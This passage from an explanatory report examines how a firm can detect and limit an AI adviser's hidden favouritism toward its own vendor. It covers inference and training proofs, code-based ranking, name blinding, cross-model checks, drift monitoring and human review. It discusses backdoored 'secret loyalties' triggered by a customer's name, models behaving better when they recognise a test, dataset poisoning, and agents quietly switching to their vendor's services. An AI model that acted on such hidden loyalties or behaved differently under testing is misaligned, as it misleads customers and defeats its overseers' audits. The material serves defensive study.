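| A reseller or the vendor substitutes another model | Settled for every reply the firm checks |
| The vendor changes M without notice | Settled, because the new model needs a new commitment |
| The vendor adds instructions about suppliers | Settled if the commitment covers them and the auditor has read them |
| The vendor serves the auditor a different model | Settled, because both sets of proofs refer to M |
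| M recognises a test and behaves better | Not settled |
| The vendor's search tool returns slanted results | Not settled unless the proof also covers the tool |
| M itself favours the vendor | Not settled |

A template for the instructions could add text only for defence contractors, so the auditor has to read the rules for inserting text as well as one example of the result. The check is simpler if the proof makes the complete prompt public, as Sable's does, because a vendor that had secretly added a sentence couldn't prove that M produced the reply from the firm's text alone.

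Proofs of the model's computation don't show that a search result or price was genuine. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that a dishonest provider could steer an agent's next step by faking a tool's output. This is another reason for the firm to run its own search tool.

The last row of the table is the most important limit. If M has a secret loyalty that activates when a customer mentions a certain contractor, every corrupted answer will come with a valid proof, because M did produce it. The auditor's result of 1 to 3 points would still be correct for the questions asked. But the proofs would be useful evidence if a whistleblower later revealed the condition. The firm could show that the audited model had given those answers, so the vendor couldn't blame a reseller or a temporary fault.

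The firm could save money by requesting proofs for only some replies, provided the vendor had to answer before learning which ones. At Sable's price, proving 10 million requests of 4,096 tokens would cost $640,000. Proving 10,000 chosen at random would cost $640 and would almost certainly expose a vendor that used another model for one reply in 1,000. If about 100 requests mentioned the contractor, the firm could have all of them proved for another $6.40. Proofs for a frontier model could cost much more, and the vendor would have to keep whatever it needed to generate them later.

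### Proofs about training data

Since a proof about a reply can't show whether M is impartial, it would help to know how the vendor trained M. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any method of convincing a checker which data produced a set of weights. One of their techniques tests whether training included a particular document, using the fact that models temporarily fit recently seen text too closely. Another technique requires the trainer to commit to the source of randomness in advance. Their techniques caught a wide variety of attempted deceptions.

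A zero-knowledge version could keep the data private. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that a vendor could compute any function of its dataset and prove that the answer is correct. So the vendor could prove how many training documents mention its storage and how many mention each rival's. It would also need to prove that M was trained on that dataset. Otherwise, it could count the documents in a cleaner one.

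That second proof is the difficult part. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that a proof of training must also cover gradients, the optimiser's stored values and random sampling. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results for models of up to 13 billion parameters. With the largest model, a check of 512 tokens took 130.6 seconds for the operations covered, not counting the commitment to the weights. At that rate, a billion tokens would take about eight years, and large models train on trillions. It is more realistic to check a sample, or only the later training, which uses far less data.

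Even with a complete proof of how a model was trained, someone would still have to judge the training data. If an attacker had poisoned the dataset, the vendor could truthfully prove that it trained the model on it.

### What deployers can buy today

A deployer can already rent secure hardware. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an informal survey from May, lists Azure Confidential VMs and Google Cloud Confidential Computing among the products. These let a deployer run an open model and obtain an attestation for its own software, but they don't make a closed model's vendor attest to anything. The survey also lists Tinfoil's Modelwrap, which links a commitment to the model's weights with the hardware's measurement. That comes close to what a deployer needs to verify which model ran.

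Commercial zero-knowledge proofs are less mature. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* examined the launch of the start-up Attestable. As of 12 August 2026, outsiders couldn't rerun Attestable's published benchmarks, and they couldn't review its security because it hadn't declared its proof system. FlashProve's code is free to use, but Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress" and tested it on Meta's model, not on Claude.

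The firm could ask its vendor for a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights before asking for proofs. FlashProve's commitment takes about 39 minutes to compute and only has to be computed once per model. If the vendor published the commitment with an audit report, an investigator who later gained access to the servers could check whether they held the weights the auditor had tested.

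## Limiting the harm of favouritism that testing misses

A model can pass every test and still favour its vendor in a situation nobody thought to check. The cloud-adviser firm can limit the damage by leaving less of the decision to the model. The firm can do this without knowing whether the model is biased, or why.

### Let ordinary code do the ranking

In the safest version of the adviser, the model turns the customer's request into a list of requirements, such as two terabytes, ten years and servers in the EU. Ordinary code then removes the products that don't qualify and ranks the rest by rules the firm fixed in advance, leaving the model only to explain the result.

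Code is also more reliable than a model at simple comparisons, and a program that sorts by price will always find the cheapest product. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested models shopping on a mock website. When otherwise identical products differed slightly in price, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest about 9% of the time.

The rules can still favour someone. Suppose the vendor's storage scores 60 for price and 95 for reliability, and a rival's scores 90 and 80. With equal weights, the rival wins by 85 to 77.5. If reliability counts for 70%, the vendor wins by 84.5 to 83. The firm should set the weights before it sees which products they favour, and perhaps let customers change them. If it wants a model's help with the rules, it can withhold the product names. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) describes having a model improve a program for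 ranking drug targets (genes that a drug might act on) while showing it only numbered features, without gene or disease names.

The model can still influence the result through the requirements. If a customer mentions using the vendor's email service and the model turns this into a requirement that storage integrate with it, the vendor's storage may be the only product that qualifies. The firm can ask the customer to confirm the requirements before the code runs. It can also have code insert the prices into the explanation, so that the model can't leave them out.

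When several products are equally suitable, the code can choose one at random. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on online tools that do the same job. A small model picked out the suitable tools and a program chose one at random, which spread the choices much more evenly. The small model almost never let in an unsuitable tool, but it missed 11% of the suitable ones. A biased model doing the filtering could leave out a rival's product in the same way, so the firm should filter with code where it can.

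### Hide the names

When a comparison needs a model's judgment, for instance because suppliers describe their support in prose, the firm can replace the suppliers' names with codes and restore them afterwards. Cuccarese had Claude rank drug targets and shares in large US companies from supplied figures, with and without names. Hiding the names changed 16% of the top 20 drug targets and 35% of the top 20 shares. The blinded lists included as many targets of approved drugs as the named lists. Cuccarese didn't compare two named lists with each other, so some of the change may be ordinary variation between runs.

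Telling the model to ignore the names is a poor substitute for removing them. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked two models for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They measured how far each answer was from the one the model gave when the prompt omitted race and gender. For GPT-4.1, the average distance was 3.85 on a log-odds scale. It rose to 4.64 when they told the model to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided without knowing them. The instructions partly reduced the average bias between groups, but moved individual decisions further from those the model made without that information. The study didn't cover suppliers, but a firm can easily remove names in software, so it has little reason to rely on an instruction.

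A description can identify a product even when the name is removed, and it can also influence the model's choice directly. In Blankenstein and colleagues' experiments, scrambling the tools' descriptions changed the models' choices more than scrambling the tools' names did. The firm should therefore rewrite every supplier's description in the same format.

Hiding names can also remove useful information. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a model was worse at predicting credit-rating downgrades from companies' calls with investors when software had masked details such as names and numbers. The paper gives the example of 10,000 layoffs, which may be a bad sign for a struggling retailer and a good one for a profitable technology firm. Similarly, a storage supplier's name can help a model judge whether the supplier will still exist in ten years. The firm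 using the model can restore some of this information by adding facts such as the supplier's years in business and recent outages.

The firm can hide the customer's name too. If a secret loyalty activates only when a request names a certain defence contractor, hiding the name keeps the trigger from the model, and the firm doesn't have to guess what the trigger is. This doesn't help if the trigger is something the model needs in order to give advice, such as the size of the contract.

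### Show the model every option

If a model recommends its vendor's storage because it doesn't generate the alternatives, including a full list of suppliers in the prompt should help. The table shows VIBench's gaps, in percentage points, for prompts with and without such a list.

| Model | Single request, no list | Single request, list | Agent, no list | Agent, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +30.9 | −3.5 | +39.3 | +39.1 |
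| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.7 | −10.7 | +13.1 | +19.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.9 | −2.4 | +5.3 | +8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +1.0 | +9.1 | +22.8 | +13.5 |
| Nova Pro | +4.9 | +16.8 | +51.0 | +10.6 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | +0.5 | +7.3 | +0.8 | +4.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +6.5 |

Listing alternatives removed Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias in single requests but did not change it when the model worked as an agent. For Nova Pro, the list greatly reduced the bias when the model worked as an agent, but the bias in single requests was larger with the list than without it. Catal and colleagues conclude that listing alternatives does not consistently reduce the bias. A list may even remind a model of its vendor's less popular services, which could explain the results for IBM's Granite.

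Leaving a supplier off the list had a much clearer effect. When the list omitted the model's own vendor, the vendor's share fell from 26% to under 1% in single requests, and from 35% to under 1% for agents. The firm can therefore use a list to control which suppliers are eligible, but it can't rely on one to make the model choose fairly among them. However, excluding the vendor would harm customers for whom its storage is the best choice.

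### Compare models from different vendors

The firm can also put each question to a second vendor's model and look into disagreements. Suppose each model gives bad advice 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors coincide fully, both are wrong in 10% of cases, and the second model adds nothing. Between these extremes, for two models with the same error rate p and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the formula is:

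chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation for models judging which of two answers was better. The table applies its results to models that are each wrong 10% of the time.

| Pair of models | Correlation of errors | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| A frontier model and a small open one | 0.07 | 1.6% |
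| Frontier models from different companies, on average | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 10.0% |

Adding a strong second model might therefore catch only four or five of every ten errors, instead of nine. A small open model looks better in the table, but it is usually wrong more often. If it is wrong 30% of the time, both models are wrong in about 4% of cases. Exactly one is wrong in about 32% of cases, compared with 8% for the pair with a correlation of 0.56. The firm would catch more errors but have four times as many disagreements to resolve.

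When there are more than two possible answers, two models that are both wrong may still disagree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both missed a multiple-choice question on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

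A larger panel adds little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine judges was worth only about two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), however, a panel of 21 judge configurations beat every individual judge, even though it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

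These studies measured mistakes, not favouritism. If a model favours its own vendor, a competitor's model has no obvious reason to share that bias. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers and other companies' models did so in 15%. Comparing different vendors' models would easily reveal that preference.

A comparison can't reveal a bias that all the models share. Across Parikh's 102 models, the most common brand in a category received 60% to 69% of the answers when he asked the models to choose or recommend one. Disagreement is also too common to be suspicious in itself. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) found that three AI systems differed on the top brand in about four queries out of ten. The firm could flag only cases where its model recommends the vendor's storage and the second model doesn't, then use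 the code's ranking to decide them. It would pay for two answers to each question and send customers' data to a second company. The second model also has to meet the same standards as a control model in a test.

### Log choices and watch for drift

Monitoring can limit how long bad advice continues, but it doesn't prevent it. A model's preferences can change suddenly. Allouah and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Flash moved from a preview to its official release, the share of its choices going to each product shifted substantially, and the model went from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top row.

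Suppose the adviser makes 1,000 recommendations a week and normally gives the vendor 30% of them. The standard error of that weekly share is about 1.4 points, so the firm could set an alarm at three standard errors above normal, or 34.3%. Chance alone would set it off roughly once in 700 weeks. A jump to 40% would almost certainly trigger it within a week. A rise to 32% probably wouldn't, but the same three-standard-error rule applied to a quarter's 13,000 recommendations would catch it about 97% of the time.

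An alarm can have an innocent cause, such as a new group of customers who already use the vendor's software, and a model that was biased from the first day would not trigger one. The firm can reduce both problems by also logging what the code would have recommended and how much more the model's choice costs. If customers sent to the vendor pay $200 a year more than the cheapest suitable option and other customers pay $20 more, the firm has reason to investigate even if the vendor's share never changes.

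To help trace the cause of an alarm, the firm can also keep snapshots of the documents the adviser can retrieve, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend. These documents change over time, and without a snapshot the firm might never learn that a supplier's brochure was in its database for only two weeks in May.

### Send high-stakes choices to a person

A human reviewer is useful only if their judgment is independent of the model's. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people received hiring recommendations from a racially biased AI and followed its preferences up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. Similarly, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

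The firm's reviewers should therefore see the requirements and the full list of products, and make their own choice before they see the model's. They also need the time and authority to overrule the model. The firm can afford this for a $100,000 contract, but not for every customer with a few boxes of invoices. Reviewing only large contracts would miss a bias that costs thousands of small customers $200 each, so the firm should also send reviewers a random sample of small cases.

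### Tell customers about the ties

When a firm offers an adviser under its own brand, customers may not know whose model it runs on. The firm can tell them which company supplies the model, that this company also sells storage, whether any supplier pays the firm for referrals, and which suppliers it compared. Ordinary code rather than the model should display this notice, because the models in the sponsored-flight experiments usually didn't mention the sponsorship.

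Disclosure is easy, but it doesn't show a customer whether a particular answer is biased. In the shopping experiments, most people didn't notice the persuasion even with labels. It is more useful to give the customer the two best alternatives, their prices and the reason each ranked lower. If the vendor's storage costs $1,400 a year and the runner-up costs $1,200, the customer can ask what the extra $200 buys.

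### When nobody can list the options beforehand

The cloud adviser can use all of these measures because it has a known set of products and a few measurable criteria. An assistant that answers any question, or an agent that writes software, needs a different combination.

| Measure | Cloud adviser | Open-ended advice | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by code | Main safeguard | Only once a search has found options | For choosing suppliers before coding starts |
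| Hidden names | For judging prose descriptions | Only once a search has found options | Not while coding, since the code must name the service |
| List of options | From the firm's database | From the firm's own search | Approved suppliers for each kind of service |
| Second vendor's model | Useful where the code can't decide | Main safeguard | For the choice of supplier, not every file |
| Monitoring | Supplier's share and extra cost | Share of answers that name each company | Scan of every file for suppliers |
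| Human review | Large contracts and a sample | Costly or irreversible decisions | Before the first file commits the project |

For open-ended advice, the firm's software has to run the search itself, because the model may not. Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 web search and asked it for recommendations in 42 categories, and it answered every time without searching. The firm could collect options from its own search and from two vendors' models, then have a model compare the options with their names removed. This would still miss any good product that neither the search nor the models found.

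A customer using a coding agent should choose the suppliers before the agent starts and name one in the instructions for every task. When Catal and colleagues named a supplier only for the first file in tests of three models, the agents used that supplier in 85% of the closely related files but only about 64% of the later, unrelated ones. When the agents dropped a competitor's service in those later files, they switched to their own vendor's about 60% of the time. An automatic check can reject any file that uses a supplier the customer hasn't approved. It won't detect whether the agent writes worse code for the approved supplier than it would have written for its vendor, so the customer also has to test whether the code works.
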